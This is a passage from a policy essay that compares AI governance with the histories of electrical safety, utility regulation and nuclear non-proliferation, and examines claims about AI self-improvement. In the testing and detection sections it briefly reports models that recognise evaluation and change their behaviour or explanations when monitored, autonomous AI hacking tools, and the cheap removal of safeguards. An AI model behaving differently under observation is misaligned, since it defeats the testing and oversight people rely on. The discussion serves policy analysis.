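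Given this concession, David's history supports patience about jobs and productivity, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI will be safe. The relevant history for that question is how people dealt with the dangers of electricity itself.

### Overhead wires and alternating current

In the 1880s New York's electric companies strung their wires on poles alongside telegraph and telephone wires. Street lighting used thousands of volts, and the insulation was poor. On 11 October 1889 a telegraph lineman named John Feeks touched a wire that should have been harmless but had come into contact with a high-voltage line. The current killed him above a Manhattan street in front of a lunchtime crowd. The state had already ordered companies to put their wires underground, and many had ignored it. After Feeks died, the city began cutting down the poles.

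By then companies were also fighting over which kind of current to use. A line delivers power equal to its voltage times its current, *VI*, but wastes *I*²*R* as heat, where *R* is the resistance of the wire. At ten times the voltage, a tenth of the current delivers the same power and wastes only a hundredth as much heat. George Westinghouse sold alternating current, whose voltage a transformer can easily raise for transmission and lower again for the customer. Edison sold direct current, and his stations could serve customers only within about a mile.

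Edison campaigned against alternating current as a threat to life and called for strict limits on voltage. Harold Brown, an engineer who had help from Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations. The limits would have protected people like Feeks but also crippled Westinghouse. The campaign failed. Edison's company became part of General Electric in 1892, and the new company sold alternating-current equipment. Engineers made high voltages tolerable by improving insulation, burying cables and placing transformers close to customers.

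Edison was right that the wires were dangerous, but his commercial motive helps explain why he favoured a remedy that would have removed a competitor when better insulation would have been enough. Legislators face the same difficulty in separating a warning from the remedy proposed with it when a company that keeps its AI models private asks for restrictions on models that anyone can download.

### Testing laboratories, insurers and the wiring code

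Fire insurers had a simpler motive, because they had to pay when insured buildings burned. In 1893 they sent William Merrill, a young electrical engineer, to inspect the wiring at the World's Fair in Chicago. In 1894, with insurers' money, he opened the testing laboratory that became Underwriters' Laboratories. Manufacturers submitted products, and the laboratory's engineers tried to make them overheat, spark or catch fire. Products that passed could eventually carry a label, and inspectors visited factories to check that later units matched the tested one. Manufacturers had a reason to take part even where the law didn't require it, because insurers could charge more to cover a building with untested equipment, or refuse to cover the building at all.

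By 1895 the United States had five competing sets of rules for wiring buildings. Insurers, engineers, architects and electrical companies met in 1896 to agree on one set, and published the National Electrical Code in 1897. The Code is a model text that becomes law only where a state or city adopts it. Many of its rules rest on the formula for wasted heat, which shows that doubling the current in a wire quadruples the heat. The Code can therefore set a maximum current for each thickness of wire and require a fuse that melts before the wire gets dangerously hot. An inspector can check the wire's thickness and the fuse by looking at them.

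AI already has partial counterparts to the laboratory. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, with the companies' cooperation, for abilities such as hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary testing before release a fairly modest measure that is useful if it gives defenders time to prepare. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has copied the insurers more closely. It has written a standard for AI agents, has auditors test agents against it, and arranges insurance for companies whose agents pass.

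AI's nearest equivalent to a wiring code is a group of technical standards. In 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, and international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for instance by assessing risks, assigning responsibility and reviewing the results. A company can meet these sensible requirements without showing that its model stays within any measured limit, whereas an electrician with a good procedure for choosing wires could still fail an inspection for choosing the wrong one.

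Such measurable limits are hard to write for AI because it has no equivalent of the formula for heat in a wire. A copper wire that passed a test in 1897 would pass it today, but a model's behaviour can change when its developer updates it, someone gives it new tools, or a user words a request differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that some models can also detect when they are being tested, and they may behave better then than they would otherwise. A laboratory can still find faults in a model, but buyers learn less from its approval than from the label on a lamp.

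Electrical safety also improved because accidents were common and mostly small. Fires left burnt wiring for investigators to examine, and there were enough of them for insurers to work out which equipment caused them. If accidents happen independently, the uncertainty in an estimate of their rate is about 1/√*n* of the rate, where *n* is the number observed. That uncertainty is about 3 per cent after a thousand fires, but about 50 per cent after four disasters.

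AI does have frequent small accidents. Chatbots invent legal cases that lawyers then cite in court, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Insurers can learn to price mistakes like these, but they can't use them to estimate how likely AI is to help someone start an epidemic. Fires in different cities are also largely independent, so premiums from many customers can cover the losses of a few. But a flaw in one AI model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers would face all their claims at once.

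Insurers also don't bear AI's losses as automatically as they bore the cost of fires. A fire policy paid for the damage whatever caused it, so insurers had to learn about wiring or lose money. They can try to exclude AI from their coverage, and in late 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, was among those that moved to do so in some of their liability policies. Much of the harm from AI may also fall on third parties, and a developer has little need for insurance against that harm unless the law makes it compensate them. Congress had to step in when private insurers would not cover the full cost of a nuclear reactor accident.

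So the Underwriters' Laboratories model suits everyday failures of AI products, where losses are frequent and someone is clearly liable. This is useful because most companies that buy AI cannot test it themselves. The model is much less suited to catastrophes. Insurers might still demand useful precautions against them, but they would have to rely on expert judgement instead of experiments like Merrill's fire tests.

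Another feature of the electrical system may transfer better. Much of its safety comes from fuses, circuit breakers and insulation in the customer's building, because a power company cannot limit its current to harmless uses. Kapoor and Narayanan want a similar approach to AI misuse, which they call resilience. They would help hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair weaknesses in their software, and screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not the customer had used AI. They point out that automated tools for finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and that defenders came to benefit from them.

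Unlike a fuse, computer security has to work against attackers, who look for whichever hospital has not updated its software, and there will always be one. Kapoor and Narayanan admit earlier changes in computer security were painful, with teenagers able to knock major websites offline. They also say the US government has so far done little to build resilience. Their plan is a good way to reduce harm at any level of AI capability, but it needs years of public spending that has hardly begun.

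### Electricity companies as utilities

Codes and laboratories made electricity safer but did not limit its price. Running two sets of wires down the same street is wasteful, so one company could usually supply a town more cheaply than several, and could then charge what it liked. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed that the state protect a company from competition and in return control its prices. He preferred this to dealing with city politicians or having cities take over the business. In 1907 New York and Wisconsin gave state commissions broad powers over electricity companies, and most other states followed within about a decade. A commission typically required the company to serve everyone in its territory and let it charge enough to cover its costs plus a reasonable profit.

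This seems to have sped up adoption. David and Wright say that utilities largely escaped regulation by towns, which allowed them to build regional networks and attract investors. Larger networks cut the cost of power, and cheaper power helped factories to electrify. This suggests that regulation doesn't always slow a technology down, though this was a particular kind of regulation, which replaced many local authorities with one.

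The same changes created a new problem. Investors bought up local utilities through holding companies, often owned by other holding companies in other states. A state commission could examine the local company's accounts but had little power over a distant parent that charged it inflated fees. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity business, and Insull's own group collapsed that year. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, almost thirty years after the first state commissions were set up. The Act made holding companies register with a federal agency and forced many of them to break up.

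Some legal scholars want to apply this tradition to AI. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, proposes rules such as requiring suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms and keeping them separate from businesses that compete with their customers. AI models resemble power networks in that training a leading model costs a great deal and each further use costs little. But AI customers don't depend on a single physical line as electricity customers do. Several companies sell similar models, and a customer can often switch by changing a few lines of software, so price control is hard to justify for models at present. The case for equal treatment is stronger for the chips and data centres that AI companies depend on, because they have fewer suppliers.

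Controlling prices would be difficult in any case. Commissions can spend months deciding what a utility may charge, which works when its costs change slowly. If the cost of a given AI capability can fall a hundredfold in 18 months, the price under review would be out of date before the commission reached a decision. Price control also wasn't what made electricity safe. Declaring AI a utility would do very little to reduce the risk of it helping people make weapons, unless the same law also added safety duties.

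### Electricity for farms and computing for the public

Even well-regulated utilities left most farmers out, because a long rural line served few customers. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line. President Roosevelt set up the Rural Electrification Administration in 1935 to make low-interest loans for new lines, and many of the borrowers were cooperatives that farmers had formed. By the early 1950s roughly nine farms in ten had power.

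Advocates of public access to AI have a similar aim, but the shortage is different. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can already use a chatbot, often for free, but university researchers can rarely afford the computing power to train or study the largest models. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in 2024 to give them some, and California has planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Small businesses seem to lack knowledge more than equipment, since 77 per cent of the owners in the Goldman Sachs survey said they would benefit from more training and resources.

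Public computing is also harder to pay for than a rural power line. A cooperative could use its poles for decades while it paid off the loan. AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years, so a public computing centre would regularly need new money to keep up.

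## The nuclear comparison, property by property

The history of electricity offers little guidance on catastrophes, so people who fear one from AI usually look to nuclear weapons. Critics answer that the two technologies are too different for nuclear rules to work. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American security researchers, set out this objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

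1. AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas the use of fission that matters most in world politics is the bomb.
2. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, which suppliers can withhold. AI has no such input.
3. A country's first bomb transforms its position at once, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance.
4. The nuclear non-proliferation regime is essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere.
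5. So rules modelled on that regime would probably fail to control AI.

The conclusion depends mostly on the claim about inputs. If a few countries could withhold something that every AI developer needed, a cartel could work even for a technology with many uses and gradual benefits. Those two properties matter because they increase what anyone gives up by holding back.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, also questioned the evidence of danger and doubted that violations would be detected. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, added that AI models are easy to copy and that companies build most of them. All these critics wrote before 2026, when new evidence emerged on several of their points.

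### Scale of harm

Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do to a city. Afina and Lewis call the nuclear danger known and quantifiable, but they found "no hard scientific evidence of an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI. They thought that talk of extinction distracted people from existing harms, especially to ethnic minorities and people in developing countries.

Some evidence of danger has since appeared. In November 2026 Google reported the first cyberattack it had seen in which AI found and exploited flaws without human involvement. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) describes the system, exploit_agent, which examined software updates, worked out which flaws they fixed, and wrote attacks on computers whose owners had not yet installed the updates. Google found stolen data on the hackers' server but did not disclose how many organisations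 they had broken into.

The same month, the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source hacking tool driven by a language model. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI said ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise attack many targets at once. Horowitz and Kahn note that having more physics PhDs also helps a country build terrible weapons, yet nobody regulates degrees like weapons. ARTEX undercuts this comparison because anyone can download it without the years of study that a physics degree takes.

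Later evidence has therefore weakened Afina and Lewis's doubts about hacking, but not their doubts about extinction. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers were mostly targeting known flaws, only faster and on a larger scale. That is a serious crime problem, but far less destructive than nuclear war. AI researchers also lack a good substitute for experience. Physicists could estimate a bomb's energy from measurements of fission before the first nuclear test, but no theory predicts how much harm a given AI model could do. Governments can now base rules about hacking on evidence, but they must still rely on expert judgement for rules against larger catastrophes.

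### Breadth of use

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023) points out that the IAEA also deals with nuclear technology in medicine, farming and law enforcement. Even so, strict limits on AI would affect almost every industry, while strict limits on enrichment inconvenience only a few.

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear technology also has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so the United States can cooperate with nearly 50 countries on nuclear energy while seeking to keep them from making either. AI has no such boundary, since a model that helps chemists design drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

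The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich disputes this account of the nuclear side in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay published by RWTH Aachen University. She argues that states negotiated the line, which was not inherent in the technology, and that most proliferation crises have been disputes over where it lay. India, for example, called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and had made the plutonium in a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes.

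She is right about the history, but the negotiators at least had something to measure. An inspector can determine whether uranium contains 5 or 60 per cent uranium-235, and a country that enriches uranium far beyond what its reactors need invites suspicion. No similar measurement exists for the hacking tools of 2026. Developers built several of them for security testing, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses. The owner's permission separates a test from a crime, and nobody can tell from the software whether the owner gave it.

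One response is to regulate what people do with AI. In *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI with industrialisation. He argues that free societies regulated particular dangerous uses of industry but did not give governments the right to requisition factories. Horowitz and Kahn likewise want existing regulators to oversee AI in their own fields, from bank loans to weapons testing. This works for a bank, which can lose its licence, but much less well for anonymous criminals. AI's wide range of uses is a good reason not to restrict all of it, but a weaker reason not to restrict the most dangerous models.

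### Scarcity of inputs

Horowitz and Kahn accept that computing power is the nearest thing AI has to plutonium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can do more with fewer chips. Klyman and Piliero concede more to the nuclear comparison. They call chips a finite physical input and estimate that the United States and China account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI.

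The contrast between AI's inputs and nuclear materials is less sharp than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. They describe nuclear technology as dependent on finite, geographically concentrated raw materials, but many countries have uranium ore. Fissile material is scarce because it is difficult to make and requires a large industrial plant, and advanced chips are scarce for much the same reason. Horowitz and Kahn's evidence shows that suppliers can withhold chips less effectively than plutonium, but their argument about cartels requires that AI have no input suppliers can withhold at all.

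Nuclear controls did not look secure at first either. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* reports that Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, expected that eight more states might have the bomb by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Australia. Of those eight, only China had tested one by then, though most experts believe Israel had also built one. Imperfect controls can still be worth having, particularly if states also have political reasons to hold back.

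### Ease of copying

The difference is much greater once a developer has trained a model. Someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium, whereas anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a released model's safeguards by training it a little further.

Events since then have strengthened this objection. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that exploit_agent used several models, some hosted locally, where no AI company could cut off the hackers' access.

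Openly released models are also close behind the best private ones. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software, estimated in September 2026 that open models trail leading American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If so, a rule that covers only those American models would delay the spread of a dangerous ability by about four months. Software companies could repair many flaws in that time, but nuclear controls have aimed to keep weapons from most countries permanently. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) also treats the speed of AI's spread as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology, and concludes that governance has to operate at "software speed".

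### Sudden or gradual advantage

A single crude nuclear weapon can change how every other country treats its owner. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 to show how much states will risk to prevent a first bomb. They think AI is more like the combustion engine, because its value depends on how well it works.

Building more nuclear weapons must have brought some added advantage, or the United States and the Soviet Union would not have built tens of thousands of them, but that advantage levels off. A country that could destroy its rival even after suffering a first strike gains little from more warheads, so it would give up fairly little by accepting a limit. One difference Klyman and Piliero list is that AI's advantages do not plateau. Each side would therefore give up some advantage wherever negotiators set a limit on AI, and they would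 have to revise the limit as the technology improved.

Hultquist's description of faster attacks on known flaws supports the gradual view, but gradual progress can still produce sudden effects. If a tool automates nine of an attack's ten steps, a hacker must still perform the tenth for every target. Once it automates all ten, the hacker can run it against thousands of targets at once.

That alone would not give any country a lasting advantage. Horowitz and Kahn admit that superintelligence might, but call the idea ambiguous and unproven. If AI could greatly speed up its own development, a small lead might become decisive, and this part of their argument would fail.

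### State or private control

Governments built the first nuclear weapons, while companies lead the development of AI. In early 2026 Anthropic and the US government clashed over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in classified military operations. A Hoover Institution podcast (2026) examined the dispute, which raised the question of whether a private company may limit what the military does with its product. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that the United States would destroy a private company that developed nuclear weapons. Patel replied that neither companies nor the Pentagon are ideal stewards of superintelligence.

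By the summer, government officials were reportedly deciding which organisations could use the newest AI models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited two unnamed people for this claim. A White House official denied that the government approves releases. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) nevertheless called the arrangement a de facto licensing system and noted that the government had not published its framework.

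Formal federal oversight of AI is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed in December, under an accord with the White House, to hire external auditors by the end of the year. Tam, in *United States*, describes federal safeguards as largely voluntary and says state laws impose firmer duties. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

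The objection about private control has therefore weakened, at least within the United States. A government can influence who gets AI companies' models without owning the companies. The US government has far less influence over a model that a Chinese company publishes for anyone to download.

### Agreement on the danger

Horowitz and Kahn say nuclear controls relied on a unique global consensus about the danger, and that there is no such consensus about AI. Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several prominent people of the early nuclear age thought nobody could stop the spread. Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA also served to legitimise nuclear technology and draw public attention away from its military side. In her account, states adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof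 ones.

More people now call for nuclear-style limits on AI. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders met at the Vatican in July and urged governments to halt both the nuclear and the AI arms races. In September, a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

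Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They stress that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. Bill Gates warned in September that agreement on AI could be harder to reach than agreement on nuclear weapons was during the Cold War, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026).

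Suspicion of the companies makes agreement even harder. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many people in the industry sincerely hold their views about safety, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors. Röhrlich's history suggests that governments can build an institution without first agreeing on everything, but they would still need to agree on what it may do.

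### Ease of detection

Plutonium and enriched uranium leave traces that inspectors can detect even in tiny amounts. Afina and Lewis credit the IAEA with discovering several violations, though they count Iraq in the late 1980s as a failure. Nuclear detection can also become easier or harder as technology changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), Allison and Herzog describe a contest between technologies that help states hide weapons programmes and those that help others find them.

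Neither software nor chips have a radioactive signature, which Hatz notes makes chips harder to detect than uranium. But people can sometimes detect the use of AI. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that the new hacking tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave easily noticed traces. Defenders cannot rely on such traces, because researchers expect the tools to improve and Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed.

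Models that recognise when they are being tested would be as much a problem for inspectors as for testing laboratories. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when researchers were monitoring it and changed its explanations accordingly. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem when they measure a uranium sample, because its composition doesn't depend on whether anyone is measuring it.

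Afina and Lewis conclude that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. That is probably right if inspectors have to find hidden software, but inspectors could also examine how known companies develop their models. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors can verify limits on that process. Such audits would cover companies that admit the auditors but would be little help in finding a secret project.

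### Lessons from the agency's structure

Backovsky and Bryson accept most of these differences but think critics give them too much weight. They attribute the IAEA's success to its independence, its legitimacy and its combination of political and technical work. In 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The agency also had 13 years to learn before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, so Backovsky and Bryson want governments to create an AI agency before they have a treaty for it to enforce.

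Their example of what to avoid is the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments that Bryson served as an expert. The United States insisted on founding terms that barred the partnership from developing high-level norms, and the partnership's steering committee took this to rule out any study of governance. Experts had to choose their own projects and ended up producing reports.

These lessons about designing an agency are sensible, but independence alone does not explain what the IAEA achieved. ElBaradei's inspectors could contradict Washington because they had visited sites and taken measurements. An AI agency without similar access could not certify that anyone was obeying a treaty. Backovsky and Bryson also say the nuclear regime depended on American leadership, and the United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments at home.

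The critics' alternatives have limits too. Afina and Lewis suggest releasing AI products in stages with strict audits, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration. This resembles reactor licensing more than their rejection of nuclear models implies, and it depends on developers submitting to it. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements about conduct, such as the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through hacking. Such a pledge might restrain governments, but it would not bind the criminals who use ARTEX.

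| Property | Nuclear weapons | AI in late 2026 | Objection to the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Demonstrated in 1945 | Automated hacking; no catastrophe | Weaker for hacking, stands for extinction |
| Breadth of use | Narrow, with a negotiated military line | Almost every industry | Stands |
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material | Advanced chips, with leaks | Overstated |
| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Weights copy at almost no cost | Stronger |
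| Strategic value | Large jump with the first bomb | Mostly gradual | Stands, unless one developer gains a lasting lead |
| Control | States | Companies, under growing US influence | Weaker in the United States |
| Agreement on danger | Slow and incomplete | More alarm, no agreed remedy | Stands, but exaggerates early nuclear consensus |
| Detection | Measurable traces | Noisy attacks, hidden software | Stands for secret projects, weaker for audited companies |

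## The claim that AI differs because it can improve itself

Neither dynamos nor nuclear bombs have ever designed better versions of themselves. People who doubt that nuclear or electrical technology can guide AI policy often expect AI to evolve "without human intervention", but that phrase can mean several things, some of which existed before computers.

### Four meanings of "without human intervention"

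The phrase "improve itself" can refer to four processes. In learning, a system gets better at a task through data or practice, without anyone writing the rules it follows. In acting, a system carries out a task without step-by-step instructions. In redesign, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In natural selection, systems copy themselves with variations, and the variants that copy most successfully become common.

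DeepMind's AlphaZero, built in 2017, is a clear case of learning. Its developers gave it the rules of chess but no human games. It played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, adjusting its neural network as it went, and overtook one of the best chess programs of the time. People had chosen the network's structure, the learning procedure, the goal of winning and the thousands of chips it ran on. The training made AlphaZero far better at chess but no better at designing programs that learn. In the 1950s, Arthur Samuel had already written a draughts program that learned by self-play.

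A computer worm acts by itself but does not learn. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that broke into computers through flaws in their software, copied itself and moved on to others. It was supposed to avoid machines it had already infected, but one time in seven it infected them anyway, so copies accumulated until the machines became very slow. It disabled several thousand computers, and Morris could not stop it. The copies were identical, so the worm could not improve through natural selection.

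Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, is harder to classify. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. This is variation and selection, but people write the test, much as a pigeon breeder decides which birds to keep. Google said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one calculation used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. So AI contributed a little to its own redesign, on a problem that people had picked.

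Fission has run without people. About two billion years ago at Oklo, in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into rich uranium ore and slowed the neutrons enough to start a chain reaction. After perhaps half an hour, the heat had boiled the water away and the reaction stopped until the rock cooled and water returned. This cycle repeated for hundreds of thousands of years. A modern reactor left unattended would also keep running or shut itself down.

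Electrical failures can also spread faster than people can respond. On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. Their current shifted to other lines, which overloaded and shut down too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The fastest stage took about seven minutes.

| Case | Learning | Acting | Redesign | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
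| AlphaZero | Yes | Within the game | No | No |
| Morris's worm | No | Yes | No | Copies, but without variation |
| AlphaEvolve | Keeps better programs | Within a set task | In a small way | Yes, by a test people wrote |
| Oklo reactor | No | Runs unattended | No | No |
| 2003 blackout | No | Spreads unattended | No | No |

A technology that designed its own successor, which then designed the next one, would be new. Earlier technologies already include processes that run by themselves and processes that their makers cannot stop.

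### Where the claim comes from

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of redesign in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough" to tell people how to control it.

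Good's paper begins with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he was not calling for restraint. He guessed correctly that artificial neural networks would be important and that machines would learn by reinforcement, but he expected the machine too soon. Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* quotes his forecast that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century.

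The contrast with nuclear weapons became a slogan in 2023. In a talk on 9 March called *The A.I. Dilemma*, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, said that "nukes don't make stronger nukes but AI makes stronger AI". They gave three main examples. Researchers had got a language model to generate its own training data and keep whatever improved its test scores. Another model had learned to make code run faster. OpenAI had released a speech transcription program, which could turn videos and podcasts into more training text.

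All three could help a company build a better model, but no AI system decided how to build one in any of these cases. Harris and Raskin acknowledged that the model that sped up code had not yet been fully applied to itself. They also set aside the scenario in which AI surpasses people and improves itself, calling it a real concern but not their subject. They rejected the comparison with electricity too, because more current does not give a system new abilities, whereas language models had unexpectedly become able to do arithmetic as they got larger. That difference is real, but people had made those models larger, so it concerns how well developers can predict the results of their own work.

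By 2026 Raskin was using almost the same words to make a claim much closer to Good's. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he argued that AI companies want to automate programming first because an automated programmer can become an automated AI researcher. That researcher would make better AI, which would make better researchers, and whoever got there first might gain a runaway lead.

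In an April 2023 talk, *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (Harari, 2023), the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that "nukes cannot produce more powerful nukes" while AI can produce more powerful AI. Earlier in the talk, he said that AI surprises its developers because it can "learn by itself" and "improve itself", as if these were the same ability. AlphaZero could learn by itself but could not redesign itself. Harari's essays from that spring concentrated on language. The one he worked on with Harris and Raskin in March based its warning on AI's mastery of language, according to Fortune. *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, published in The Economist on 28 April, after the talk, had the same focus.

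In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), an interview with the IMF's magazine, Harari distinguished AI on different grounds, saying it was the first technology able to make decisions and create ideas by itself, whereas an atom bomb could not decide whom to bomb. His claim does not depend on self-improvement, since an AI system could make decisions and create ideas without ever contributing to AI research.

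Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, made a broader case in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023). According to a summary on the website Prometheus Root, he thinks AI is hard to contain because it gives small groups great power, develops very quickly, has countless uses, and is increasingly autonomous. A review in Issues in Science and Technology quotes his claim that AI systems are "conducting their own R&D cycles", which would count as redesign. Yet according to a critical review from Air University, the US Air Force's college, Suleyman also counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies and treats the present wave, which combines AI with synthetic biology, as the 25th. He evidently thinks a technology can be one of a series and still be harder to control than the others.

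Suleyman thinks people can also lose control of machines that do not improve themselves. In an excerpt from the book, he says the bomb's designers could no more prevent a nuclear war than Henry Ford could prevent a car accident. Inventors have little say in how other people use their inventions. Anyone who argues that self-improvement makes AI special has to identify some loss of control beyond this.

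### Tool or agent

In GZERO Media's *The risks of reckless AI rollout with Tristan Harris*, Harris and the political scientist Ian Bremmer disagreed about whether AI is a tool. Harris asked listeners to imagine a hammer that thinks about hammers at a PhD level, invents better ones, duplicates itself and makes money. He said this was "not a tool" but more like an intelligent species. Bremmer replied that AI is a tool in the sense that it responds to incentives that people with profit motives have built into it.

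Harris's hammer example combines redesign, copying and acting, so it makes an AI that does any one of these seem to do them all. Harris was saying that AI was not yet doing such things autonomously when Bremmer interrupted him. Harris then turned to the incentives of the companies, which he thinks are racing to build AI that can improve itself. By then the two men's views were close, since both were describing decisions made by people.

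Harari distinguishes AI from a tool by whether it can invent. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he says that a coffee machine counts as AI only if it offers a drink that nobody had thought of. In a guest essay for Barnes & Noble, he makes the same point about Gutenberg's press, which could copy the Bible but not write a commentary on it. AlphaZero passes this test because it found ways of playing chess that surprised grandmasters, but it could not design a better AlphaZero.

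His claim that no earlier technology could make decisions also needs qualifying. In 1943 German and American forces began using torpedoes that steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. The crew that fired one did not always know which ship it would hit. Such a torpedo chooses among a few targets by a fixed rule, whereas an AI agent can choose among many plans that its developers never considered. This difference in range is enormous and makes an agent much harder to test, but it developed gradually.

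Existing rules would also still apply to AI if it were called an agent. An employer can be liable for a driver's negligence, and a dog's owner for its bites, although neither the driver nor the dog is a tool. Liability depends on who put them to work and who should have supervised them. Harris is right that a company cannot treat an autonomous system like a hammer, which does nothing until someone picks it up. The company therefore needs to supervise the system more closely, and Bremmer's point about incentives helps explain why it might not.

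### The argument in premises

The case against using the older precedents can be put like this:

1. Earlier technologies improved only through human work.
2. AI can do the work of improving AI.
3. The improvement can continue without human decisions.
4. The institutions that people built for earlier technologies work only if people set the pace of change.
5. So those precedents fail for AI.

The argument's conclusion is about what will happen, but premises 2 and 3 are only about what AI can do. A company that could leave its AI to redesign itself could also decide not to, or a government could forbid it, and people would still set the pace. The conclusion follows only if premise 3 means that the improvement will continue without human decisions, which is much harder to establish.

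The conclusion also doesn't depend on premise 1. If institutions work only when people set the pace, they fail if people stop setting it, whether or not steam engines were ever used to build other steam engines. Premise 1 matters because it may explain why premise 4 is true. People who had only seen human engineers improve a technology had no reason to design rules for anything else.

### Whether earlier technologies improved only through human work

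Taken literally, premise 1 is false. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of a coal mine, and the coal fueled more engines. Later engines drove the machine tools that cut parts for better engines. Even the slogan about nukes has exceptions of a sort. A breeder reactor can make more fissile plutonium from uranium-238 than it consumes, and a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off a much bigger explosion.

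In these cases the technology supplied power, materials or precision, and people supplied the design. Computers also do work that used to count as design. Nobody could arrange the billions of transistors on a modern chip by hand, so engineers use software to do it, and the finished chips run the next version of the software. Engineers still decide what the chip should do and whether the result is good enough.

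A critic with long programming experience argues in Persuasion that self-improving software is just as familiar. Early programmers wrote in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. Later, they could write in languages such as Fortran, and programs called compilers wrote those instructions for them. Programmers at the time dismissed using these languages as not real programming. In the critic's view, asking a chatbot for a program in English is the last step in the same development, and a person still has to specify the task.

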